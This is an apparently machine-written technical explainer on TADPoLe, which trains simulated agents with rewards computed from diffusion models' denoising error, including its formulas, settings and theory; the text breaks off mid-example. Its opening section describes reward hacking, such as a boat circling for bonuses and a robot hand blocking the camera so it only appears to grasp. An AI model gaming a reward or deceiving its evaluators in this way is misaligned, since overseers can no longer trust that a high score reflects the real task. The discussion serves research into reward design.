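# Training agents from a text prompt with the denoising error of diffusion models

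## How diffusion models use text, and why agents need rewards

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a caption into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The network can also score pictures it didn't generate. If a simulator draws a virtual robot's actions, the network can score the drawing against a caption such as "a person kneeling", and a learning algorithm can use the score to train the robot. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced TADPoLe, the first method to do this with a general-purpose model instead of one trained on recordings of the task.

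### Rewards, and the trouble with writing them

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error inside an environment, often a physics simulator. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a simulated humanoid means the positions and speeds of its joints. The agent takes an action, such as pushing harder at one knee. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for a little less:

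$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy so that its expected return goes up. The reward is the agent's only information about what the task is.

A programmer can easily write a reward for standing up, because the simulator tracks the body's position, but definitions of standing differ. In the humanoid environment used in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), the reward depends on the height of the centre of mass. In the one that Luo and colleagues use, it depends on how straight the spine is. Neither environment comes with a reward for kneeling or doing the splits, and it isn't obvious how to write one. If the reward for kneeling depended only on a low torso, a humanoid lying on its face would score just as well.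 With an extra term for knees on the ground, crawling would score well too. A third term, for an upright back, would have to be weighed against the first two, and the weights change what the agent ends up doing. *RDA* (2026), which proposes an automated system for designing rewards, describes the general difficulty as having to encode several, often competing, objectives in a single number.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the height, 0.1 times a term for the work done at the joints, and 0.05 times the backward slide. Weights like 0.05 come from adjusting and retrying, not from first principles. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one whose reward came from about 900 human judgments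 of which of two clips looked more like a backflip. Those judgments took a person under an hour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports similar tuning in work on self-driving cars. It covers eight publications whose authors described how they arrived at their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

A slightly wrong reward can ruin the result, because training searches for whatever scores highest. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward that the agent optimises. Reward hacking occurs when the agent does well on the proxy but poorly on the true reward. One of the paper's examples is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. An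 example more relevant to rewards computed from images comes from the OpenAI project, where people judged a robot hand through a camera. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A network that scores a two-dimensional rendering can be fooled in the same way.

Skalse and colleagues also give a formal test. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

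$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a proxy score of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms gets 0, but their true scores are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal exists, even though it ignores the kitchen. Omissions are rarely harmless in general, though, because over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy avoids reversals only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

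This is a demanding standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not settle whether training will produce a good or bad policy. That has to be found by experiment. In the experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, both rewards rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A high proxy score late in training is therefore weak evidence of success, so evaluation needs a separate check. This can be a ground-truth reward (the simulator's hand-written reward, kept aside for evaluation) or, for kneeling and the splits, people watching the videos.

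### Learning to remove noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that most later image models build on. Take a clean image $x_0$ from the training set and draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size. Pick a noise level $t$ at random, from 1 to 1000, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule, with $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, so the image fades as the noise grows. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of about 0.95 at level 100 and the noise has a weight of about 0.32. At level 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at level 1000 almost none of the image remains. Other models use different schedules, so the same level can mean a different amount of noise.

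The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared distance between its prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ and the noise that went in, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\, t,\, \epsilon}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \,\right].$$

Ho and colleagues reached this form by dropping a weighting from the loss they derived. This change puts more emphasis on the heavier noise levels during training, and it made the generated images much better.

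A prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the clean image, because rearranging the mixing formula gives $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two predictions as mathematically equivalent. The network can do well on light noise by smoothing over speckle, but under heavy noise many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, so a good prediction depends on what the network has learned about how pictures usually look. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a small part of it, up to 1000 times in the original version.

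Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimated that training the most powerful pixel models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. To reduce this, they first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only in the latent grid. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the image model in TADPoLe, works this way. According to the model card that Microsoft Azure hosts, its encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per cell, so a 512 by 512 colour image goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The encoder discards mostly fine detail that people would not notice, but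 a score computed on latents cannot reflect anything it discards. From here on, $x$ can stand for an image or for its latent.

### Adding the prompt

To make the model follow text, Rombach and colleagues attach a text encoder, which turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then bring those vectors into the image. Each location in the image supplies a query vector, and each word supplies a key and a value. The closer the match between query and key, the more of that word's value flows into that location. Training uses captioned images and the same loss, with the caption as an extra input:

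$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \,\right].$$

When a caption helps the network predict the noise, using it lowers the loss, so over many examples the network learns to rely on captions. The loss does not directly measure whether an image matches its caption.

In practice the pull of the caption turned out to be too weak for the sharpest results. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthened it with a small change to training. With some probability they replaced the condition with an empty one, so that a single network learned to denoise both ways. Their condition was an image category such as "malamute" instead of a full sentence, but text-to-image models took over the method unchanged. Dropping the condition 10 or 20 percent of the time worked about equally well, and 50 percent was worse. The trained network can then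 give two estimates for the same noisy image, the conditional prediction (with the prompt) and the unconditional prediction (without it). Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

At $w = 0$ this is the plain conditional prediction. Larger values of $w$ push each generation step further in the direction set by the prompt.

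Strong guidance makes pictures easy to recognise, but they resemble one another and often have oversaturated colours. On 64 by 64 images, with the condition dropped 10 percent of the time, raising $w$ from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which measures how confidently an image classifier recognises what is in the pictures, from 54 to 260. The FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, improved briefly at $w = 0.1$ but rose from 1.8 to 26 overall. An image on which the prompt has a very strong effect may therefore not be realistic. This matters for TADPoLe because one part of its reward is the squared length of the difference between the two predictions.

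A text-to-video model applies the same method to a stack of frames. It predicts the noise in all of them jointly in one pass, so the prediction for each frame depends on the neighbouring frames. This helps when training an agent to walk, because an image model scores each frame separately and, as Luo and colleagues observe, cannot be expected to detect speed or, in some cases, direction. Flow-matching models, common among newer generators, mix image and noise along a straight line and predict the velocity along that line (the noise minus the image) instead of the noise alone.

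### Denoising as a reward

In TADPoLe, the simulator renders a frame after each action. The method adds noise to the frame and runs a frozen diffusion model on the result, once with the task prompt and once without. It then compares the two predictions with each other and with the noise it added. If the frame shows what the prompt describes, the prompt should change the prediction noticeably and bring it closer to the true noise. This comparison gives a reward at every step, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that this reward reflects how well the frame matches the task, but the prompt could improve the prediction just because the frame contains a person, whatever the person is doing. They warn that for some prompts the reward may depend more on the noun than on the rest of the phrase, and the agent may simply stay still.

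Both ideas are slightly older than Luo and colleagues' method. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, made 3D objects from text by adjusting an object until a frozen text-to-image model needed to change little in its rendered views. They named the technique score distillation sampling, and Luo and colleagues cite it as their inspiration. DreamFusion can pass corrections back through the renderer to the object, but an agent changes the picture only through its actions and the simulator's physics, so it needs reinforcement learning. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used denoising to judge existing pictures. They labelled an image by finding the caption under which the model best predicted the added noise. Before diffusion models served as rewards, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP, a pretrained network that maps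 images and captions to vectors in a shared space. They rewarded a humanoid for the similarity between its rendered frame and a one-sentence prompt.

All of these projects use the term "zero-shot". For the reward, it means that the pretrained model stays unchanged and nobody supplies demonstrations, preference labels or a reward formula for the new task. The agent still needs a lot of training, and TADPoLe's humanoids train for two million steps. The task also need not be new to the pretrained model. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images that almost certainly includes people kneeling, and Li and colleagues concede that for zero-shot classifiers in general it is unclear whether the test images lie within the training distribution. On robot-arm tasks, Luo and colleagues use the term even more loosely, since they add a sparse success signal, a reward the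 simulator gives only when the task is done.

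## How the reward is computed from rendered frames

TADPoLe scores the agent after every action, so each score must take little compute. The method therefore runs only one round of noise prediction and doesn't generate a finished picture. *Text-Aware Diffusion Policies*, the method's forerunner by Luo and Sun, described the agent as a trainable video renderer because its actions decide what the simulator draws next. Luo and colleagues build on that description. If a policy produces frames, a model trained on captioned pictures can score them.

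### From an action to two predictions

At step $k$ of an episode, the policy receives the state $s_k$ and picks an action $a_k$. The simulator computes the next state $s_{k+1}$ and renders it as a frame $o_{k+1}$. The reward for $a_k$ depends on this new frame. In Luo and colleagues' algorithm, the policy takes only the state as input, and only the diffusion model receives the frame.

Next, the method draws one sample of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$, uniformly from 400 to 500, and mixes the noise into the frame:

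$$\tilde{o}_{k+1} = \alpha_t\, o_{k+1} + \sigma_t\, \epsilon.$$

Since Stable Diffusion 2.1 works on latents, $o_{k+1}$ here stands for the frame after the encoder has compressed it.

The frozen network then makes a conditional and an unconditional prediction:

$$\epsilon_c = \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{o}_{k+1}, t, y), \qquad \epsilon_u = \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{o}_{k+1}, t).$$

Both predictions start from the same noisy frame at the same noise level, so only the prompt $y$ can make them differ. The model card in Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* mentions the "v-objective", under which a network predicts a fixed mixture $v$ of noise and image. An implementation that uses such a network must first recover the noise estimate as $\alpha_t v + \sigma_t \tilde{o}_{k+1}$.

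### The alignment and reconstruction terms

The alignment term is the squared distance between the two predictions:

$$r^{\text{align}}_k = \lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u \rVert^2.$$

The agent tries to maximize this term, which measures how much the prompt changes the network's noise prediction. Luo and colleagues reason that without a prompt, the network moves the noisy frame towards the nearest clean picture. With a prompt, it can move the frame further, towards the kind of picture the prompt describes, but only if the frame already contains something that fits. A prompt about something absent should have less effect. They offer this as intuition, not as a derivation. The term does not include the true noise, so it is also large when the prompt changes the prediction a lot but makes it less accurate.

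The reconstruction term brings the true noise in:

$$r^{\text{rec}}_k = \lVert \epsilon_u - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon \rVert^2.$$

One term of the reward is positive when the prompt brings the network's noise prediction closer to the noise added to the frame, and negative when the prompt moves it further away. Luo and colleagues connect this term to natural-looking behaviour. A network that recovers the noise exactly has in effect reconstructed the frame, and they take this as a sign that the frame looks natural by the standards of the training images.

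TADPoLe uses the conditional error only by subtracting it from the unconditional error, even though that argument would support rewarding a low conditional error by itself. Suppose one frame has an unconditional error of 0.100 and a conditional error of 0.099, and another has errors of 0.300 and 0.299. Both get a reconstruction term of 0.001, although the first is much easier to denoise, perhaps only because it is mostly empty sky. A diffusion classifier can use the raw conditional error because it compares several captions on the same picture. In TADPoLe the prompt stays fixed and the pictures change, so rewarding low raw error could teach the agent to move out of the camera's view and leave a plain background.

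Because of the subtraction, the term doesn't penalize an awkward pose that the network denoises badly, as long as the prompt improves the prediction as much as it would for a graceful pose. The term therefore measures naturalness only to the extent that the prompt improves the prediction, which is narrower than the motivation Luo and colleagues give for it.

### Weights, symlog and a worked step

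To combine the terms, the method multiplies each by a constant, compresses each with a function called symlog, and adds the results:

$$r_k = \text{symlog}(w_1\, r^{\text{align}}_k) + \text{symlog}(w_2\, r^{\text{rec}}_k), \qquad w_1 = 2000,\; w_2 = 200,$$

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(1 + |x|).$$

Symlog leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and compresses large ones as a logarithm does, but it also accepts negative numbers, which the reconstruction term can produce. Luo and colleagues take the function from earlier work on world models by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. They suggest that it brings the raw scores of different diffusion models and environments to roughly the same scale, so that one pair of weights can work for all of them. Rescaling by an observed minimum and maximum, or by a mean and standard deviation, would require estimating those quantities first.

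The following example works through one step with invented numbers. Luo and colleagues write the terms as squared lengths but call the alignment term a mean squared error, which would also divide by the number of entries in the latent. The example assumes the terms are averaged this way.

| | Raw value | After weighting | After symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment term | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 0.693 |
| Reconstruction term | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.182 |
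| Reward | | | 0.875 |

A second frame might have an alignment term of 0.002, because the prompt changes the network's prediction four times as much, and a reconstruction term of −0.001, because that change makes the prediction worse. The weighted values are 4 and −0.2, which symlog turns into 1.609 and −0.182. The reward is 1.427, higher than the first frame's, because the formula doesn't require both terms to be high and its weights favour alignment. At the values in the table, a small increase in the alignment term adds six times as much reward as an equal increase in the reconstruction term.

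Luo and colleagues chose the weights so that the reward would stay roughly between 0 and 1 at each step. They then compared five pairs of weights on humanoid standing and walking, which have ground-truth rewards in the simulator, and used the best pair for everything else. A new task such as kneeling therefore needs no hand-written reward, but its reward formula uses weights that were selected on two tasks with ground-truth rewards.

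### Handing the reward to the learner

The method stores each state, action, reward and next state in a memory, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on that memory. Luo and colleagues use TD-MPC, which they describe as the first documented algorithm to solve the simulated dog's tasks when given ground-truth rewards for walking. The reward formula does not depend on which algorithm is used.

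TD-MPC learns a compact model of the environment and plans with it. To pick an action for the humanoid, it samples 512 candidate sequences of up to five actions and predicts how each would turn out. It keeps the best 64 and samples new candidates around them, for a total of 12 rounds. A small network, which TD-MPC trains on the stored TADPoLe rewards, predicts the rewards in these sequences. The diffusion model therefore runs only on frames that the simulator has rendered, which saves a lot of computation.

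The method draws new noise at every step, so the same pose gets a somewhat different reward each time it occurs. The small network is trained on many such rewards and tends towards their average. Luo and colleagues still list the repeated resampling as a limitation, because the same prompt can lead to different behaviour in different training runs. They leave making runs converge to a consistent policy for later work.

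### Why the noise level is in the middle

The noise level determines how much the prompt can affect the denoising error. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the frame's latent has a weight of about 0.65 and the noise about 0.76 at level 400. At level 500, the weights are about 0.53 and 0.85. The frame keeps its broad layout at these levels but loses much of its detail.

Suppose the noise is much lighter and the frame shows a person standing, as the prompt asks. The network can restore the picture almost as well without the prompt, so the two predictions are nearly the same and the alignment term is small. Luo and colleagues note that with too little noise, the reward may even fall as the frame matches the prompt better. With very heavy noise, hardly any of the frame is left. They expect the network to fill in general structure whatever the prompt is, so the two predictions are again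 similar, and a matching frame scores about the same as a mismatched one. With moderate noise, enough structure remains for the prompt to help, but too little for the network to restore the frame well without it.

The evidence for using noise levels 400 to 500 is two plots of the reward across noise levels and the fact that agents trained with this range learned. One plot compares a matching and a mismatched prompt for a single image, and the other compares a matching and a mismatched image for a single prompt. In both, the gap between match and mismatch is small at either end and substantial in the middle. These comparisons can show that a usable range exists for those pictures, but not that the same range suits every pose, prompt or camera distance. For example, noise that leaves a standing figure easy to make out may hide the position of a hand.

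Luo and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to fully denoise noised frames of a simulated dog under the prompt "a dog walking". Starting from noise level 500, the model restored frames of a walking dog fairly accurately. When the dog had collapsed, the model tended to draw a dog standing or walking, so the result differed more from the original frame. Starting from level 700, it made up much more of the picture in both cases, but it kept more of the original structure when the dog was walking.

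These pictures support the reconstruction term well, since a prompt that turns a fallen dog into a standing one leads the network away from the true frame. They support the alignment term less well, because the prompt seems to have changed the result a lot on the frame of the fallen dog, which fails the task. The alignment term could still be lower there than for a walking dog, but checking that would require an unconditional version of each picture, and all the published ones use the prompt.

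### Scoring motion with a window of frames

A single frame cannot show whether a movement matches the prompt, so for prompts about movement Luo and colleagues replace the image model with AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model. This version, called Video-TADPoLe, scores a window of $n$ consecutive frames at once. It adds a separate noise sample to each frame, and the network predicts the noise in all of them together, once with the prompt and once without. The method then computes alignment and reconstruction terms for each frame, using the same formulas as before.

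A frame belongs to several windows. With $n = 4$, the tenth frame of an episode is the last frame of the window 7–10, the third of 8–11, the second of 9–12 and the first of 10–13. Its reward is the average over all four. If $r^{\text{align}}_{k,j}$ and $r^{\text{rec}}_{k,j}$ are the terms for frame $o_{k+1}$ in the window where it comes $j$-th, then

$$r_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[\, \text{symlog}\!\left(w_1\, r^{\text{align}}_{k,j}\right) + \text{symlog}\!\left(w_2\, r^{\text{rec}}_{k,j}\right) \right].$$

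The idea is that a good frame should fit the prompt whether it comes at the start, in the middle or at the end of a movement. Setting $n = 1$ gives the ordinary TADPoLe formula, but with a video model. For longer windows, an implementation can process each window once and store the scores of all its frames, instead of recomputing the window for each frame.

Because the method averages the reward over windows of frames, part of an action's score depends on later frames, and the method can complete the reward only once the simulator has rendered $n-1$ more frames. The same pose can also earn different rewards depending on the frames around it. This is desirable for walking, since a raised foot is good in the middle of a step and bad if it stays in the air. However, a window of four or eight frames is too short to show whether a humanoid has been walking in a circle.

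Video-TADPoLe uses heavier noise, at levels from 500 to 600, which Luo and colleagues found performed better. They suggest this is because information leaks between neighbouring frames. Each frame has its own noise, so a patch that is lost in one frame may be fairly clear in the next, and the network can copy it across. Where the background does not move, averaging four noisy copies halves the noise. The network could then denoise the window well without using the prompt or any knowledge of how dogs and people move. Heavier noise makes this shortcut less useful. The finished pictures from level 700 are consistent with this explanation, because AnimateDiff reconstructed the dog videos better from that level than Stable Diffusion did frame by frame.

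Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, used an even higher noise level, 700, for all their robot-arm tasks. They note that a frame at that level can look virtually the same as pure noise to the human eye. They also added a stride $s$, which moves the window forward by $s$ frames at a time instead of one. With a window of 8 and a stride of 4, each frame away from the ends of the episode falls into two windows instead of eight.

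### Model sizes and computing cost

Luo and colleagues list the size of each component, in millions of parameters:

| Component | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AnimateDiff v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 866 | 1,313 |
| Text encoder | 340 | 123 |
| Image encoder | 34 | 34 |
| Image decoder (unused) | 49 | 49 |
| Total | about 1,300 | about 1,500 |

AnimateDiff uses a different text encoder because it builds on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its denoising network is larger and includes a motion module, which connects frames over time and was trained on WebVid-10M, a large collection of captioned videos. Neither model's decoder is used, because computing the reward requires only the predicted noise, not an image.

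For each step, ordinary TADPoLe renders one frame, encodes it, and runs the denoising network twice. The prompt never changes during training, so the text encoder needs to run only once. In the 2025 paper, by comparison, a video model took 25 denoising steps to generate each plan for a robot. Two predictions per step still take far more computation than a hand-written reward, which needs a few lines of arithmetic. If the method scores every one of a humanoid's two million training steps, it makes about four million predictions with a network of 866 million parameters to train one policy for one prompt.

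Video-TADPoLe needs more computation than TADPoLe. With a stride of 1, nearly every new frame completes a new window, and the network has to denoise all $n$ frames in it twice. An episode of 300 frames contains 293 windows of length 8 with a stride of 1, but only 74 with a stride of 4. Luo and colleagues ran every experiment in the 2024 paper on a single V100 GPU and don't report the time per step.

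### What the user still has to choose

The user writes a sentence instead of a reward formula, but several other decisions affect the score, most obviously the wording of the prompt. Luo and colleagues call the humanoid "a person", although the simulator draws a jointed figure that doesn't look like a real person. Their 2025 prompts also include "action figure" for the humanoid and "pharaoh hound" for the dog, which are closer to what the simulator draws. For the robot arm, "opening a door" became "a robot arm opening a door". A person would read both versions as the same instruction, but the diffusion model turns them into different text vectors, which produce different rewards. The user has no direct way to give one word of the prompt more weight than another.

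The scenery also matters, and Luo and colleagues changed the terrain in the humanoid and dog environments to green grass under a blue sky. The public code, brown-palm's *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)*, does this with an image file for the grass, another for the sky, and replacement files for the dog and the humanoid. The prompts mention neither grass nor sky. The change was probably meant to reduce the domain gap, since Stable Diffusion learned from internet pictures, where a dog on a lawn is much more common than a dog on a bare simulator floor. If the network denoises the whole scene poorly, its other errors may obscure the difference between a standing and a fallen dog.

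The best evidence that scenery can determine whether an agent learns a task comes from work with a CLIP reward. When Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid to kneel, it succeeded in 36% of trials with the original textures and camera. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. They also could not train an agent on a toy problem, in which a car has to climb a hill, until they added textures to the hill and the car. They conjecture that realistic scenes are closer to CLIP's training images. The same may well hold for a diffusion model, but Luo and colleagues report no run with the original terrain, so it is unknown how much of TADPoLe's success depends on the grass. Realism does not seem strictly necessary, because TADPoLe also had some success with a robot arm in a synthetic-looking environment, though it also had a sparse success signal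 there.

These rewards can measure only what the camera captures. A hand hidden behind the body doesn't affect the pixels, so it doesn't affect the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced a camera that followed the humanoid with a fixed one, angled slightly down, because the original view made some of their tasks impossible to judge. TADPoLe scores one view at a time. Luo and colleagues suggest combining several cameras in future work, which would make it harder for an agent to earn a high reward by looking right from only one side, but would require more predictions per step.

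Window length and noise level also need tuning. In the 2024 experiments on walking, Luo and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and reported the best one for each task. With 8 or more, the agents learned coherent, repeated movements, but their poses matched the prompt less well. The 2025 paper nevertheless uses 8, with a stride of 4. Settings can also differ between a paper and its code. The 2024 paper describes the robot-arm experiments as reusing the setup for poses, which means noise levels from 400 to 500, but the brown-palm instructions give an example robot-arm command with a base level of 500, the value those instructions use for walking.

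The 2025 paper proposes a test called policy discrimination, which avoids a full training run for every combination. The test computes the reward for one video of the task done well and one of it done badly under many settings, and keeps the settings that score the good video higher. The paper reports that these settings can be reused for new prompts in the same environment. But the test needs a recording of a good performance, and TADPoLe's main attraction is that it doesn't need one. The test also compares only two videos, while an agent in training will produce many thousands of frames that resemble neither.

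## What the denoising error measures in theory

Under ideal conditions, the reconstruction term estimates how much more probable a frame is with the prompt than without it. This follows from how diffusion models learn, and it justifies the reward better than intuitions about natural-looking frames do. The alignment term is less well justified, because in theory it can be larger for a frame showing failure at the task than for one showing success.

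### From the training loss to a likelihood

A diffusion model defines a probability density $p(x \mid y)$, which measures how likely the model is to generate the picture $x$ from the prompt $y$. Computing it exactly isn't feasible, because it would require adding up every path of gradual noise removal that could end at $x$. *Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on this density that needs little more than the denoising error. The paper's model doesn't take prompts, but the same derivation works when the network receives one.

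Suppose the model has to move a noisy frame from level $t$ to a slightly lighter level $s$. Anyone who knew the clean frame $x$ could write down the distribution of the result, which is a Gaussian with a known centre. The model uses a Gaussian of the same width, centred according to its own estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean frame. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two Gaussians of equal width it depends only on the distance between the centres, and here it comes to

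$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{SNR}(s) - \text{SNR}(t)\right)\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{SNR}(t) = \alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2.$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the noise gets heavier. Adding up these costs over smaller and smaller steps gives an integral. Since the error in $\hat{x}$ is the error in the predicted noise times $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, the integral also has a form with the noise prediction:

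$$-\log p(x \mid y) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2\right] d\lambda + C, \qquad \lambda = \log \text{SNR}.$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the network's predictions. The integrand is the conditional error, so reducing that error raises a lower bound on the likelihood.

The usual training loss averages the same errors but weights them unevenly over $\lambda$. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) shows that all the common training losses are versions of this integral with an extra weight on each noise level. Only a constant weight gives the bound. Developers use other weights because they produce better pictures, as *V-GRPO* (2026) also notes.

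### The reconstruction term as a log ratio

Subtracting one bound from another doesn't generally give a bound on the difference, so interpreting the reconstruction term requires an equality. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023) proved one in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* for an ideal denoiser, the predictor with the lowest possible average squared error. For a noisy frame, this denoiser returns the average of all the noise samples that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability given the frame.

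Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, apply the equality twice, once with the caption and once without. The constants cancel:

$$\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_u - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon \rVert^2\right] d\lambda.$$

The expression in brackets is TADPoLe's reconstruction term. The left side is pointwise mutual information. It is positive if the prompt makes the frame more probable and negative if it makes the frame less probable.

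By Bayes' rule, the left side also equals $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$. The prompt stays the same during training, so $\log p(y)$ is constant and the ideal score ranks frames by $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that a given frame would have the prompt as its caption. Raw conditional error can't be interpreted this way because it also depends on how common the frame is in general.

The probability of a caption isn't quite the same as success at a task. People rarely caption a photograph "a person standing" when the person is also cooking or waiting for a bus. They may be more likely to mention kneeling if the person is praying or proposing marriage. Training with a perfect log-ratio reward would therefore teach an agent the version of a pose that best predicts the caption, including any cues in the scene that the agent can influence. However, no frame can score above $-\log p(y)$, because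 $p(y \mid x)$ cannot exceed 1.

### What the estimate assumes

The equality requires an ideal denoiser. A real network's average error exceeds the ideal error by the average squared distance between its predictions and the ideal ones. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* also reports that some published models did worse at certain noise levels than a simple denoiser that treats the data as Gaussian. For a single likelihood, such mistakes push the average estimate in a known direction. But the log ratio is the difference between two imperfect errors, so it could be too high or too low, as Kong and colleagues point out. They still expect reasonable estimates because neural networks are good at this kind of regression. There is less reason to expect this for a rendered humanoid, which looks unlike most of the network's training images.

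The score must also cover all noise levels, with equal weight per unit of $\lambda$. In Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, $\lambda$ runs from about 7 at the lightest noise to about −5.4 at the heaviest. TADPoLe uses levels 400 to 500, where $\lambda$ runs from roughly −0.3 to −0.96, about a twentieth of the range. Within this band, sampling levels uniformly gives nearly the correct weighting. The band probably contributes more than a twentieth of the log ratio, because very light and very heavy noise contribute almost nothing.

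Kingma and Gao show that the error at one noise level is the slope, along the noise scale, of a likelihood bound for noisy pictures. For an ideal denoiser, the reconstruction term summed over a narrow band, unlike the whole integral, therefore measures how much the log ratio grows between the band's heavy end and its light end. The term counts only what becomes recognisable in a frame between level 500 and level 400. A figure's upright posture adds nothing if it was already recognisable at level 500, and neither does a hand position that becomes clear only at level 200.

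The third condition is enough noise samples. Li and colleagues found that the error for one picture and one caption varies widely between noise samples, and that even thousands of samples were not enough to tell captions apart reliably by their absolute errors. The difference between two captions was much steadier when both used the same noise. TADPoLe benefits from this within a step, since its two predictions share one noise sample. But the agent has to choose between frames, and different frames get different noise. Averaging over many steps helps, but TADPoLe applies symlog to each noisy score before averaging, so even the long-run average is not exactly a log ratio.

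### How the two terms are related

Let $d = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u$ be the change that the prompt makes to the prediction. The alignment term is $\lVert d \rVert^2$. Substituting $\epsilon_c = \epsilon_u + d$ into the reconstruction term and expanding the square gives

$$r^{\text{rec}} = 2\,d \cdot (\epsilon - \epsilon_u) - \lVert d \rVert^2.$$

This holds for any network. The first term is positive when the prompt moves the prediction towards the true noise, and the second term penalizes the size of the move. The same quantity equals $2\,d \cdot (\epsilon - \epsilon_c) + \lVert d \rVert^2$.

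With an ideal denoiser and a fixed noisy frame, the possible noise samples average to $\epsilon_c$ if the clean frame came from the prompt's distribution, meaning pictures that carry this caption. The first part of the second form then averages to zero, so the expected reconstruction term is $+\lVert d \rVert^2$. If the clean frame was instead drawn from all pictures regardless of caption, the average noise is $\epsilon_u$, and the first form gives an expected value of $-\lVert d \rVert^2$.

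The alignment term is the same in both cases. It gives the size of the expected reconstruction term but not its sign, and the sign is needed to distinguish frames that fit the prompt from generic ones.

Kong and colleagues nevertheless have a good reason for using the alignment version. Over pictures paired with their own captions, the two terms have the same average, and the alignment version is less noisy because it doesn't contain the random sample $\epsilon$ directly. They also state that it does not equal the log ratio for an individual picture. An agent early in training mostly produces pictures that don't match the prompt, so the equal averages do not apply to them.

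### Two poses

An example shows how much the terms can differ. Suppose a frame is a single number, +1 for a standing figure and −1 for one lying down, and both are equally common. Captions are always correct. Let $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, let the noise drawn be 0, and let the prompt be "standing". The noisy frame is then 0.6 or −0.6.

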